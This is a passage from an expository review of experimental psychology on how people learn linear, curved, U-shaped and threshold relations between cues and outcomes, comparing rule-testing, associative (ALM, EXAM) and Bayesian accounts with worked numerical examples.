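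In Earle's study, people told not to deliberate did better with a noisy inverted U. This complicates the idea that people need deliberate reasoning to learn anything other than a rising relation, which Rolison's experiments support for negative cues. But Earle changed several things at once, and the speed of judgement may not have been what mattered. The intuitive participants also saw graphical values instead of numbers, and Malmi's comparison of lines and numbers suggests that the display alone might have helped.

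### How far people fail to learn

Earle's students who had just practiced a linear relation for 60 trials failed at a two-cue task. People do much better in function learning experiments, which typically have one cue and often no random error. In an early example, Carroll (1963) marked 26 positions along a narrow rectangle. Participants studied 15 of them with the correct responses, then responded to all 26. For one group, the rule linking position to response was quadratic. Holzworth reports that people learned pairs that followed a continuous rule more efficiently than random pairs and extended the rule to the 11 positions they had not studied. This took six rounds, or about 90 pairs.

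Busemeyer and colleagues describe similar results from later experiments. With quadratic relations, people predict almost as accurately for new cue values inside the training range as for the values they trained on. Outside that range they are less accurate, but their predictions go in the right direction. People can even learn the cyclic relations that Byun used. "Not learned at all" is therefore too strong as a general description of how people learn U-shaped relations, though it fits some people who had few trials, a competing linear cue and no hint about the shape.

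The number of trials matters more for a U than for a line if the cue's values follow a bell curve. The table uses the same measure of evidence as the earlier comparison of rising and falling lines. It models the U as a parabola centred on the average cue value, and compares both the U and a sloping line with a flat line.

| Distance of cue from its average | Share of trials | Share of evidence for a slope | Share of evidence for a U |
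|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 standard deviation | 68% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 to 2 standard deviations | 27% | 54% | 22% |
| More than 2 standard deviations | 5% | 26% | 59% |

More than half of the evidence for the U comes from the most extreme cues, which appear in about one trial in twenty. In 60 trials, a student would see about three of them, and there is a 44% chance that at least one end of the range would have none. With 200 trials, that chance falls to 2%. Random error makes this worse, because a student who sees one surprising answer at a very high cue can easily dismiss it as chance. An experimenter can avoid most of this problem by showing every cue value equally often, and Byun and Delosh both found that presenting the values in increasing order also helped people learn quadratic relations.

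The size of the bend should matter too. Dracup had people use two cues to sort cases into two groups, as a doctor might sort patients by disease, and told them only which group was correct. In some experiments, the best rule included squares and products of the cues because the correlation between the cues differed between the groups. People seemed to use this difference when it was large, but not when it was moderate or when the correlations were large but negative. The results are further evidence that people can learn a nonlinear relation from outcomes if it is pronounced enough, although these rules were not U-shaped.

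## Learning curves that flatten, accelerate or jump at a threshold

People who expect the outcome to rise in a straight line with the cue predict badly when the relation is U-shaped. They predict fairly well when it keeps rising, even if it curves, so they may never notice the curve.

### Five rising relations

Byun's 1995 dissertation, *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, compared a straight line with four curves that rise all the way. Two were power functions, in which the outcome depends on the cue raised to some power. One of these flattened as the cue increased, and the other got steeper. The third curve was logarithmic, which also flattens, and the fourth was an S-shaped logistic curve.

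Busemeyer and colleagues rank the straight line as easiest to learn, followed by the flattening power function, the steepening power function, the logarithmic curve and the logistic curve. The average errors in this table come from Lucas and colleagues.

| Relation | How it rises | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Positive linear | Steadily | .15 |
| Power, negatively accelerated | Fast, then more slowly | .23 |
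| Power, positively accelerated | Slowly, then faster | .20 |
| Logarithmic | Fast, then more slowly | .30 |
| Logistic | Slowly, then fast, then slowly | .39 |

The two accounts differ only in how they order the power functions. Those functions are only .03 apart, so it is safest to treat them as equally hard. Busemeyer and colleagues point out that the logarithmic and logistic curves bend more than the others. How much a curve bends therefore seems to matter more than whether it flattens or steepens.

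The errors include some inaccuracy in producing the response, which is one reason the figure for the straight line is well above zero. They also vary between experiments. In another of Byun's experiments, the average error was .20 for a straight line and .35 for a square-root curve. The square root is also a flattening power function, but its error was higher than that of the logarithmic curve in the table. Straight lines were easiest in both experiments, but the order of the curves is less certain.

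DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) included a U-type relation, a quadratic, for comparison. Lucas and colleagues list the study's average errors as .10 for a straight line, .15 for a rising exponential curve and .24 for the quadratic, so the exponential curve was closer in difficulty to the line than to the quadratic.

### Too low on the bulges, too high in the sags

Byun's participants made predictions that followed a straighter line than the relation they were learning. They guessed too low where the curve bulged upward, as the logarithmic curve does throughout, and too high where it sagged, as the logistic curve does in its lower half.

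A learner who mixes up neighbouring cues will make the same errors. Suppose she can't fully separate the answer for the current cue from the answers for the cues on either side, so she predicts the average of the three. The table applies this averaging to three invented relations.

| | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 | Cue 4 | Cue 5 | Cue 6 | Cue 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening curve | 10 | 34 | 49 | 58 | 64 | 67 | 70 |
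| Her predictions | – | 31 | 47 | 57 | 63 | 67 | – |
| S-shaped curve | 10 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 68 | 70 |
| Her predictions | – | 14 | 24 | 40 | 56 | 66 | – |
| Jump | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Her predictions | – | 10 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | – |

On the flattening curve, her predictions are too low wherever the curve bends. On the S-shaped curve, they are too high in the lower half and too low in the upper half. The jump turns into a ramp, with large errors on either side of it and none elsewhere. A straight line would come through unharmed, because the average of two neighbours on a line is the value in between. (Busemeyer and colleagues' associative model reproduces people's errors by blending neighbouring cues in much this way.)

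A learner who assumes a straight line would also guess too low in the middle of the flattening curve, but too high at the top. The best-fitting line predicts 22, 50 and 78 at cues 1, 4 and 7, where the correct answers are 10, 58 and 70. By contrast, a learner who blends neighbours can't predict above 70. If an AI's accuracy levels off at high confidence, only the learner who assumes a straight line would overestimate the accuracy of its most confident answers.

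### How the bend comes in with practice

Summers, Summers and Karkau (1969) showed 64 undergraduates slides of simulated blood cells and asked them to predict each cell's age from two visible features. Each student learned a linear, multiplicative or exponential relation over an unusually long session of 640 trials. According to Holzworth, students began by using a linear function, made more valid use of the nonlinear components as the trials went on, and generally ended up closest to the function they had been trained on.

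Some of this must have been learning to combine the two features. But Busemeyer and colleagues, citing a 1991 study by Sawyer, report the same sequence for S-shaped logistic curves. People's early predictions correlate best with a straight line, but their correlation with the true curve grows steadily until it is the stronger of the two.

A J-shaped relation is partway between a rising curve and a U. De Klerk and Vroon (1974) gave three groups of eight people a single cue with a J-shaped, reversed-J or U-shaped relation to the outcome. The J was easiest to learn, the reversed J was harder and the U was hardest. We would expect this order if people start by assuming a rising line, since the J mostly rises and the reversed J mostly falls.

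Brehmer's theory said that people choose from a set of shapes they already have in mind. His earlier experiments had found only the two straight lines, the U and the inverted U, so J-shaped rules were a problem for the theory, and he studied them in 1975. He trained two groups of ten undergraduates on J-shaped relations in which the cue correlated .90 with the criterion. The J's differed in their mix of linear and quadratic components. Holzworth reports that students could learn them, and that the two groups' stated hypotheses and predictions were very similar. Either people have more shapes in mind than Brehmer had found, or they can put together new ones.

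Two follow-ups in 1977, each with 32 undergraduates, tested what makes a J-shaped relation easier to learn. In one, a more valid cue helped, and students learned positive J's more efficiently than negative ones. In the other, Brehmer and Kuylenstierna varied the pause after students saw the correct answer. The length of the pause made no difference for J's or for negative linear relations, although a longer pause should help people who build a rule from the latest trials. Holzworth's summaries don't give the exact curves, so it is hard to tell how much students had to learn a change of direction rather than just a bend.

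### Straight on which scale?

All of this assumes that a relation that is straight on paper is also straight to the learner, but Koh and Meyer (1989) found a case where it wasn't in *Induction of Continuous Stimulus-Response Relations*. Six students at the University of Michigan saw two vertical bars separated by a gap of between 2.5 and 75 millimetres. They pressed a key once to start and again to stop, trying to produce the duration that corresponded to the width of the gap. Two beeps then marked out the correct duration, except for four gaps in the middle of the range, for which the students never got feedback. They saw each of the 12 gaps 60 times in each of five sessions.

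The correct durations followed a power function in which a gap eight times as wide called for a duration about twice as long. On ordinary axes, this curve flattens strongly. The students' durations were still close to it in the first session, and the students did as well on the four gaps without feedback as on the others.

In another experiment, the rule was a straight line, with the correct duration equal to 453.5 milliseconds plus 10.9 for every millimetre of gap. At first, the students responded as if the rule were a power function, with durations that were too long for middling gaps and too short for narrow and wide ones. For a gap of 18.3 millimetres, the line gives 653 milliseconds, whereas a power function that agrees with the line at both ends of the range gives about 850. By the fifth session, the students' responses were close to the line.

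Koh and Meyer's explanation is that people start with a bias towards power functions, which become straight lines when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. These scales show equal ratios as equal steps, so going from 5 to 10 is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. The experiment's linear rule curves upward on these scales because it starts at 453.5 milliseconds rather than zero. Students who had to learn a logarithmic rule, which curves the other way, made the opposite errors. Their durations were too short in the middle and too long at both ends, including for the widest gaps, and some of this error remained after five sessions. A learner who expects a straight line on these scales should make these errors, whereas blending neighbouring answers would have made the durations for the widest gaps too short.

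Byun's results needn't conflict with this. Busemeyer and colleagues treat the perceived length of a line as roughly proportional to its real length, so when both cue and criterion are lines, a straight relation should look straight. Koh and Meyer used a different task, turning a width into a duration, and tested only a handful of students, though each did thousands of trials. Researchers can't apply an order of difficulty from one pair of quantities to another, including pairs that involve percentages, without knowing how people perceive both.

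### Jumps, plateaus and separate rules

There is much less evidence on true thresholds, partly because of how psychologists have divided the subject. Busemeyer and colleagues define function learning as learning continuous relations. Relations that jump belong to category learning, in which people usually choose between labels, such as heart disease present or absent. A task in which people estimate a number on both sides of a jump doesn't fit neatly into either field.

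Of Byun's five curves, the logistic comes closest to a threshold, and it was the hardest to learn. If difficulty grows with the amount of bending, a jump should be harder still. But it could also be easier, because a person can put the rule into a few words, such as "low up to here, high after that." Byun's results can't show which is right, because all five curves were smooth. Carroll's 1963 comparison of continuous and scrambled pairings can't either. Scrambling the pairs of a straight-line rule raised the average error from .03 to .94, but a scrambled rule jumps at almost every cue rather than only once, as a threshold does.

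Researchers have also given plateaus little attention. Logarithmic curves and flattening power functions get less steep but never become flat, so only the logistic curve has anything like a plateau. If cues follow a bell curve, people may also see few trials on the plateau, just as they see few at the ends of a U. A plateau that begins 1.5 standard deviations above the average contains only about one trial in 15.

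People's expectations about cues outside the range they have seen could make a plateau harder to recognise. Busemeyer and colleagues report that people trained on the middle part of a flattening exponential curve continued to predict higher outcomes for cues above that range. They were right, because the curve did keep rising, but the same habit would be wrong for a curve that had reached its ceiling. Byun also found that people relied on prior knowledge when predicting outside the training range, even after learning the relation inside it very well.

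Abrupt changes of slope are better understood, since everyone in McDaniel's study could predict accurately around the point of a V-shaped relation. People could do this by learning a separate rule for each side, and there is good evidence that they divide up tasks like this.

Azuma and Cronbach (1966) asked people to learn a score that was always the same weighted sum of several cues, so one rule would have been enough. According to Holzworth, people instead isolated part of the problem, found a rule that worked there, and handled the rest separately. Armelius and Armelius (1976) asked 100 people how they had made their predictions in tasks with two cues. Forty-six described different rules for different combinations of cue values, seven described a single rule, and the other 47 gave incomplete or inconsistent answers. Those with several rules did best and those with a single rule did worst,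 though seven people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke, in *Population of Linear Experts* (2004), call this knowledge partitioning, meaning that people keep what they know in separate parcels that may contradict one another. Lucas and colleagues describe an example from an earlier study, in which firefighters learned two different relations between wind, slope and the speed of a fire, depending on whether the fire was labelled an ordinary forest fire or a back burn, which crews light to limit later damage.

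In Kalish and colleagues' three experiments, the training data had no labels to prompt people to split it, and a single curve could have explained it. People's predictions still suggested that they believed in several overlapping straight lines. The model that came out of this work learns a curve as a series of short straight pieces, as Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues describe in *Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes*.

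A learner like this should handle a threshold well, because two flat lines describe it almost completely. But if the lines overlap, people may not settle on where one ends and the next begins. Near the jump, they could then predict a high outcome on some trials and a low one on others for the same cue. The average of these predictions would look like a gentle slope even if nobody had learned one, so an experimenter would have to look at individual predictions to tell the difference.

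### Placing a cut-off

People can make correct yes-or-no decisions without knowing the whole curve. Suppose the question is whether the criterion will be above 40 for the jump in the earlier table. The best-fitting straight line misses the correct values by about 12 on average, and by more than 20 just before and just after the jump. But the line is below 40 for cues 1 to 4 and above 40 for cues 5 to 7, so someone who relies on it answers correctly for all seven cues.

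A cut-off is also quick to learn when the jump is clean. Suppose the cue is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100, and the outcome jumps from low to high well inside that range. After 20 trials, a person can put the cut-off halfway between the highest cue that went with a low outcome and the lowest cue that went with a high one. On average, this misjudges only about 2% of new cues. If the curve rises gradually instead, the cut-off is harder to find, but a small error in placing it matters less, because "low" and "high" are almost equally good answers near it.

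Björkman (1965) compared estimating with sorting into categories in experiments on a ball rolling down a chute. When people estimated how long the ball would take, Holzworth reports, their answers were distorted roughly as if they had squared the true time, and training did not make them more accurate. They did learn to sort the times into categories, even from watching without feedback on their answers. This shows that people can improve at sorting a quantity without getting better at estimating it, but not how much easier sorting is, because the two kinds of response are scored differently.

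People who give the same yes-or-no answers may still have learned differently shaped relations. Lee, Lovibond and colleagues, in *A Mixture of Experts in Associative Generalization*, describe people who learned that an aqua rectangle led to an electric shock and a slightly greener one did not. Some then expected a shock from colours similar to aqua, while others concluded that bluer rectangles were more likely to lead to a shock. Both groups gave the same answers for the training colours, but on a scale from green to blue, the first had learned something like an inverted U and the second a rising relation. Participants in Li and Steyvers's task could likewise have done well with little more than a cut-off.

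## Why rising straight lines are learned first: three kinds of explanation

In all these experiments, people behave as if they expect the outcome to rise in a straight line with the cue. Psychologists have described this expectation as the first rule people try, as a set of associations they bring to the task, and as a high probability they give to rising lines before seeing any data. Any of these would explain why people learn rising lines fastest, but each implies something different about how people's predictions change during training and what they will predict for cues they have never seen.

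### Trying one rule after another

Brehmer proposed in 1974 that people start with a set of rules in mind, some stronger than others. A learner picks a rule, usually a strong one, and tests it against the correct answers. If it fails, she picks another. On this account, people learn rising lines fastest because they tend to try that rule first.

This explanation would be circular if the only sign of a rule's strength were how quickly people learned it, so Brehmer measured strength separately. He ran five experiments with 140 students. According to Holzworth, the first three measured the strength of four rules by "estimation and production", which presumably means that students judged some relations and came up with others. The rising line was more available to students than the falling line, and the U was the least available. In the fourth, students learned the four relations at the relative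 speeds these strengths predicted. In the fifth, Brehmer asked students which rules they were testing, and they tested them in the predicted order.

Brehmer, Kuylenstierna and Liljergren (1974) then gave 128 students one of the same four relations, with either a more valid or a less valid cue. The strengths from the earlier experiments predicted how often students mentioned each rule. The rules students stated also matched curves fitted to their predictions more closely for straight lines than for U-shaped rules. A student who said the relation was U-shaped might therefore not have made predictions that followed a U. She may have had trouble applying the rule, or she may have named one only because someone asked. If she named it only because someone asked, verbal reports are weak evidence for the theory.

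People also seem to be bad at testing curved rules. In a 1976 study, Brehmer gave 18 high school students specific rules to test. Holzworth reports that they tested nonlinear rules less accurately than linear ones, and that they found any rule harder to test when the true relation was nonlinear. They also used the same amount of information whether the cue was strong or weak, although someone with a weak cue needs more trials to be equally sure. So even when people think of a U-shaped rule, they may wrongly reject it.

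Carroll and Rosenberg (1976) came to a similar view from a different task, in which 80 students looked for the response that produced the best outcome. Neither gradual adjustment nor function learning fully explained what the students did. The results were consistent with a hierarchy of strategies, in which people turn to a complex strategy only when simpler ones have failed.

Busemeyer and colleagues point out that Brehmer's theory doesn't specify how people reject a rule or choose its slope and height. Without these details, the theory can predict the order in which people learn relations, but not how many trials each one takes.

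Students could learn J-shaped relations, but they might have done so either by picking whole rules from memory or by building them. If people built rules purely from the data, rising and falling J's should be equally easy, because the trials contain as much information about one as the other. Since rising J's were easier and a longer pause after feedback didn't help, Brehmer concluded that people build rules from elements already in memory and use the data only to test those rules.

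León-Villagrá (2020), in *Representational Principles of Function Generalization*, also argues that people build functions by combining simpler ones. Theories with a fixed set of candidate functions did not easily explain the variety in people's predictions for new cues, whereas combining a small set of simple functions would produce that variety. However, a theory of this kind predicts less. Brehmer's four rules came with measured strengths, but we can't use a theory of combinations to rank J-shaped against U-shaped relations until someone works out how easily people put each of them together.

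### Links between cues and answers

Busemeyer and colleagues showed that a model with no rules at all can reproduce much of the order of difficulty. Their associative learning model, or ALM, has one row of nodes for possible cue values and another for possible answers, with a link from every cue node to every answer node. Each trial has four steps:

1. The cue *x* activates the cue nodes, and the nearest ones most strongly. The node for cue value Xᵢ gets an activation of aᵢ = exp(−γ(Xᵢ − x)²), which is a bell curve that gets wider as γ gets smaller.
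2. Each answer node adds up the activation that reaches it through its links, so oⱼ = Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ.
3. The model gives answer j with a probability equal to oⱼ divided by the total for all the answer nodes.
4. The correct answer *z* produces its own bell curve over the answer nodes, fⱼ = exp(−γ(Yⱼ − z)²). Each link then changes by α(fⱼ − oⱼ)aᵢ, where α is the learning rate.

The formula in the last step, the delta rule, changes the links in proportion to the error and mainly affects links from nodes close to the cue just shown.

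These steps don't favour rising lines. Flipping the answer scale turns a rising line into a falling one, and the equations work the same either way. If the links start at random values, the model therefore learns rising and falling lines equally fast. To reproduce the advantage for rising lines in Naylor and Clark's data, Busemeyer and colleagues had to set the starting links so that the model began by giving the cue's value as its answer (y = x).

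The table shows what these starting links do when the correct rule is y = 100 − x. For simplicity, it uses an invented learning rate of .2 and leaves out the spread of activation to neighbouring nodes.

| Trials so far with each cue | Answer to cue 10 | Answer to cue 50 | Answer to cue 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| 1 | 26 | 50 | 74 |
| 3 | 49 | 50 | 51 |
| 10 | 81 | 50 | 19 |
| Correct answers | 90 | 50 | 10 |

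After three trials with each cue, the model gives almost the same answer to every cue. On average, Malmi's students did much the same after seeing 100 pairs of scores with a perfect negative relation.

The right starting links are not obvious. ALM failed to reproduce the order of difficulty of Byun's five rising curves when it started from y = x, but succeeded when the lowest cue was linked to the lowest answer, the highest cue to the highest answer, and the rest in proportion. However, Slovic found that learning depends mainly on how similar the answers are to the cues, which suggests that people do start by copying the cue. Both kinds of starting link could be right, since Slovic used numbers and Busemeyer and colleagues simulated experiments that used lines. Either way, the researchers chose the starting links to match the results, so ALM represents people's preference for rising lines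 without explaining where it comes from.

The idea implies that a cover story can change which line is learned faster. Busemeyer and colleagues give the example of predicting a patient's activity from the amount of a sedative, where most people would expect a falling line. If ALM's starting links matched that expectation, it would learn the falling line faster than the rising one.

### Scrambled pairs and ordered cues

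In *Functional Learning*, Carroll (1963) assumed that people matching one scale to another look for a continuous function and only need to work out its parameters. He argued that associations could not explain why people learn smooth relations faster than scrambled ones. If people learned only by association, a scrambled list should be no harder to memorise, because it contains the same cues and answers.

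Carroll's results fitted his theory well. Holzworth reports that even the people who studied random pairs gave answers that were continuously related to the cues. Carroll also found no sign that they were correcting their answers towards the individual pairs they had studied.

Busemeyer and colleagues gave ALM the same pairs and the same number of trials. In this simulation, the model started with no bias toward rising lines.

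| Average error | Straight line | Quadratic | Scrambled line | Scrambled quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | .03 | .58 | .94 | 1.29 |
| ALM | .03 | .13 | .21 | .29 |

The errors fall in the same order for the model and for people, though their sizes aren't comparable because the model's come from its average answers and people's come from individual ones. When a cue activates its neighbours, a smooth relation is easier to learn than a scrambled one because each trial also teaches the model roughly the right answer for nearby cues, instead of the wrong one. If the bell curve is very narrow, ALM learns scrambled pairs as fast as smooth ones, so Carroll was right about models in which activation hardly spreads.

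These simulations suggest that falling lines and U's are hard for different reasons. ALM learns falling lines more slowly than rising ones only if it starts with a preference for rising lines. It learns quadratics more slowly than lines even without that preference, probably because blending neighbouring cues distorts a curve but not a straight line. If people learn in a similar way, a cover story that removed the expectation of a rising line would make falling lines as easy to learn as rising ones, but U's would still be harder.

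The benefit of ordered training trials is no longer good evidence for rule testing, because ALM also benefits and doesn't test hypotheses. Presenting the cues in increasing order helped people learn quadratic and cyclic relations, but made no difference for rising lines. Psychologists had assumed that an orderly sequence helps people test hypotheses. In Busemeyer and colleagues' simulation of Delosh's experiment, ordered cues reduced ALM's average error from .044 to .031 for the quadratic and from .033 to .028 for a falling line. ALM may benefit because it has just learned the answers for cues close to the next one.

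### Beyond the cues people have seen

A person who has found the rule can apply it to any cue, but someone who has only formed associations has no basis for predicting outcomes outside the training range. In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) tested this by asking 108 students to predict a level of arousal from the amount of an unknown substance, both shown as horizontal bars. The amounts could range from 0 to 100, but the 200 training trials used only amounts from 30 to 70. Each student learned a straight line, a flattening exponential curve or an inverted U, and then made 45 predictions without feedback.

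By the end of training, students' predictions were off by an average of 2.4 points on a 250-point scale. For new cues inside the training range, they were off by only 3.2. For cues outside that range, nearly everyone continued in the right direction, well past any answer they had seen, but their predictions drifted too low for the straight line and too high for the exponential curve and the inverted U.

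Neither simple theory predicts this pattern. ALM barely goes beyond the answers it has learned, while a model that fits a polynomial rule extends the straight line and the inverted U almost perfectly.

DeLosh and colleagues therefore added a step to ALM and called the result the extrapolation-association model, or EXAM. It learns associations as ALM does. When a new cue appears, it finds the most similar training cue, recalls the answers for that cue and its neighbours, works out the slope between them, and continues along a straight line:

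answer = Y(Xᵢ) + [Y(Xᵢ₊₁) − Y(Xᵢ₋₁)] / [Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₁] × (x − Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is the most similar training cue, Xᵢ₋₁ and Xᵢ₊₁ are the cues on either side of it, and Y is the answer the model has learned for each. A cue at the edge of the training range has only one neighbour, so the edge cue itself takes the place of the missing one.

For the inverted U in the experiment, the correct answers were about 191 for a cue of 65 and 177 for a cue of 70. If those were the last two training cues, EXAM would continue downwards at 2.9 points per unit of the cue and predict 118 for a cue of 90. The correct answer is 77, because the true curve gets steeper. Students also predicted values that were too high. The curve falls almost to zero at both ends of the scale, but the predictions of the 29 students who extended it in both directions averaged about 63 at the low end and 81 at the high end.

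DeLosh and colleagues fitted each model only to the last 50 training trials, then used it to predict the test answers without further adjustment. EXAM's predictions were the closest overall, but they were less accurate for low cues on the straight line. When the researchers used the same settings for all three relations, EXAM extended the line correctly, whereas students' answers were too low.

In a second experiment, DeLosh and colleagues told 24 students only to learn each pair as it came up, and never mentioned that cues and answers were related. These students still extended the inverted U in nearly the same way, so they did not need to be looking for a rule. In the first experiment, students did equally well with 8, 20 or 50 different cues, although 50 pairs should be harder to memorise than 8. DeLosh and colleagues suggest that the closer spacing of the 50 cues may have made up for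 this.

Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke's population of linear experts also combines associations with lines, but its lines exist from the start, while EXAM constructs a line only when producing an answer. The lines have different slopes and heights, and training strengthens the links between each cue and the lines that predict its outcome well. Giving the rising lines stronger starting links can represent the usual preference for them. Where two lines compete for the same cue, a person's answers can form two separate clusters, whereas a single curve with random error would produce only one.

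### Giving each shape a probability

In a Bayesian explanation, the learner starts with a prior, which is the probability she gives each possible relation before she sees any data. After each trial, she raises the probability of the relations that predicted the answer well and lowers the rest. If she strongly expects a rising line and the true relation is different, she learns it more slowly, but enough data will overcome her expectation.

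The following invented example uses the inverted U from the first section. Random error with a standard deviation of 20 limits the best possible achievement to .64. The learner considers only two relations and starts by thinking the rising line is 100 times as likely as the inverted U. The last row shows how much a typical trial with each cue multiplies the odds in favour of the inverted U when that is the true relation.

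| | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 | Cue 4 | Cue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Inverted U (true) | 10 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Odds multiplied by | 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1 | 7.4 |

Each round of five trials, one with each cue, multiplies the odds in favour of the inverted U by about 20. The odds are 5 to 1 against it after the first round and 4 to 1 in favour after the second. Most of the evidence comes from cue 5. Without that cue, each round would multiply the odds by only 2.7, and the inverted U would not become more likely than not until the fifth round.

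Real learners have a harder problem, because they can also adjust the line. A flat line at 30 fits these answers better than the rising line does. If the inverted U started out 100 times less likely than the flat line, it would become the more likely of the two in the third round.

But people learn much more slowly than this. With these numbers, 60 trials would overcome odds of about a billion to one against the inverted U. In Hammond and Summers's experiment, after 100 trials with no random error, people without task information still got most of their achievement from the linear part of the relation. Their task had two cues and a more complicated curve, so the comparison is rough, but a prior would have to be absurdly strong to explain such slow learning by itself. People probably also fail to use much of the evidence, for example by forgetting earlier trials or attributing surprising answers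 to chance.

Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues' 2015 model covers far more than two relations. It uses a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to a whole family of functions. The researcher specifies the family by choosing a formula, called a kernel, for how closely the outcomes at any two cue values should be related. One kernel allows only straight lines and another allows quadratics. A third allows any smooth curve, using a bell curve much like ALM's to make outcomes similar for neighbouring cues and nearly independent for distant ones. The model combines several kernels and gives rising lines the highest prior probability, followed by falling lines, with curves much less probable.

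A Gaussian process predicts the outcome for a new cue by adding up earlier outcomes, weighting each by how its cue is related to the new one. This looks like learning by association, but Griffiths and colleagues point out that the same calculation can also be written as fitting a rule and updating beliefs about its coefficients. A learner who compares each cue with remembered examples and a learner who works out a formula can therefore make identical predictions, so an experimenter can't always tell them apart from predictions alone.

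Unlike ALM, a perfect Bayesian learner ends with the same beliefs whatever the order of the trials, because multiplying the same factors in a different order gives the same result. She may still make smaller errors during an ordered sequence, when each new cue is close to the last. So a benefit of ordered training counts against the Bayesian account only if it persists in a later test where everyone answers the same questions.

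### Passing answers from person to person

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) studied what relations people expect by using iterated learning. One person learns a relation and then makes predictions. The next person receives those predictions as the correct answers and learns from them, and so on down the chain. Chains started with a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped relation or random pairs, but the answers tended to drift towards a rising straight line whatever the starting point.

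Bayesian theory predicts this drift if everyone in a chain has the same prior and picks a relation at random according to its probability after training. Each person's answers then reflect both the data and the prior, so the influence of the original data fades as the chain gets longer. Eventually, people produce each relation in proportion to its prior probability.

But learners who only form associations would produce a similar drift. Suppose each person's answers are four-fifths what they were taught and one-fifth the rising line they started with, which has a slope of +1. If the first person is taught a falling line with a slope of −1, the answers have a slope of −.6 after one person, −.28 after two, about zero after three and +.73 after nine. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people expect a rising line, but it doesn't show that they calculate probabilities.

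### Where the explanations disagree

One difference is how far learning from a single trial generalizes. If a relation changes halfway through training and only low cues are shown after that, ALM adjusts its predictions only for low cues, while someone who has a single line in mind will adjust her predictions for high cues as well.

*Learning in a changing environment* compares ALM with a Bayesian model that learns each relation as a whole, using three experiments in which the relations between several cues and the outcome changed during training. Both models fitted the first two experiments. The third, designed to separate them, gave more support to learning relations as a whole. Participants also showed good insight into what they had learned. These results are a problem for ALM, but they don't favour Bayesian learning over rule testing, because a person who tests rules also changes her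 predictions for every cue at once.

Rule testing predicts that a person learning a falling line will switch from a steep rise to a steep fall when they reject the rising rule and try the falling one. ALM predicts that their answers will change gradually, passing through a flat line. Group averages can't distinguish the two, because the average also looks flat when half the group has switched.

The shortage of steep falling lines in Malmi's experiment fits gradual change better than a switch of rules. But his students made no predictions until they had seen all the pairs, so they had little chance to test rules.

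Tests of what people carry over from one task to another could also distinguish the explanations. ALM links particular cue values with particular answers, so learning one U-shaped relation should not help much with another that turns at a different point and has different answers. Brehmer's theory can explain a benefit if practice strengthens the U-shaped rule, and a Bayesian learner can assign U-shaped relations a higher prior probability after seeing one. León-Villagrá argues that people often learn the type of function instead of its details, and can carry this knowledge over when they can tell from the context that the next task has the same structure. If so, experience can also change people's expectation of a rising line.

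One explanation may not fit everyone. Of the 36 students who learned the inverted U in DeLosh and colleagues' first experiment, 29 extended it beyond the training range at both ends and five extended it only at the low end. The other two kept giving answers they had learned in training, much as a simple associative model would. Their predictions within the training range did not distinguish them from the other students. Herzog and Goldwater (2025) found evidence that people differ consistently in whether they rely on rules or on remembered examples, so a group's average learning curve may combine results from people who learn in quite different ways.

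## Knowing the rule, applying it, and the feedback that helps

Rule testing, learned associations and Bayesian inference are all explanations of how people discover a relation. Someone who has discovered the relation can still predict badly, because she also has to work out the answer for each new cue, and do so the same way every time.

Deane, Hammond and Summers (1972) thought that psychologists should measure knowledge of a rule separately from the ability to apply it. Earlier studies had found that people did poorly and improved slowly when they used complex, nonlinear relations, but a single score can't show whether a person has the wrong rule or applies the right one badly. Holzworth reports that two experiments with 100 undergraduates supported the distinction. Also in 1972, Hammond and Summers argued that poor predictions often come from a lack of "cognitive control", their term for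 consistently applying what one knows, rather than from a lack of knowledge. If so, some of the people who seemed unable to learn a U-shaped relation may have known more than their predictions showed.

### Two students with the same score

The lens model equation, which showed whether people had learned the line or the bend, also separates knowledge from consistency. When the parts that the two formulas miss are unrelated, the second half of the equation is zero, which leaves:

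achievement = G × Re × Rs

Re depends only on the task. Researchers treat G, the match between the person's formula and the task's, as a measure of her knowledge, and Rs, the match between her predictions and her own formula, as a measure of her consistency.

Suppose a task has two unrelated, equally useful cues and an Re of .90. One student ignores the second cue and follows the first exactly. Another gives both cues the right weight, but her answers to the same cues vary from trial to trial.

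| Student | Knowledge (G) | Consistency (Rs) | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores one cue | .71 | 1 | .64 |
| Uses both cues erratically | 1 | .71 | .64 |

Both fall equally short of the .90 a perfect student would reach, but only the first would benefit from learning that the second cue matters.

The second half of the equation matters again if the formulas allow only straight lines but the task has a bend that the second student has partly noticed. If the unexplained parts of her answers and of the correct answers correlate at .50, the second half adds .50 × .44 × .71, or about .16, and her achievement is .79. Some of what looked like inconsistency in her answers was knowledge of the bend. Researchers can avoid this mistake by adding the square of each cue to both formulas, so that G and Rs take the bend into account.

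A high G doesn't always indicate good knowledge. In a 1992 paper listed in Holzworth's bibliography, John Castellan showed that G tends to be high, so researchers should interpret it cautiously. In this example, a student who gave one cue three times as much weight as the other would still have a G of .89.

### Applying a rule one already knows

Brehmer (1971) had people assign numbers to lines according to a rule. They did best when the rule was a rising straight line, worse when it was a falling one, and worst when it was a U or an inverted U. People learn these relations from outcomes in the same order, so part of the difficulty in learning experiments may come from applying the rule.

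The same weakness appeared in a task with several cues. Brehmer and Qvarnström (1976) gave 64 undergraduates a fictitious medical diagnosis task. The students knew how much weight to give each symptom and the shape of its relation to the disease. According to Holzworth, they still followed nonlinear rules less well than linear ones.

Time pressure makes the difference larger. Rothstein (1986) trained 80 undergraduates on straight or curved relations and then made them hurry. They still knew the rules equally well but applied them less consistently, and only when the task included curves. Rolison's extra memory load did not disrupt people who had learned to use negative cues, but those cues had straight relations to the outcome.

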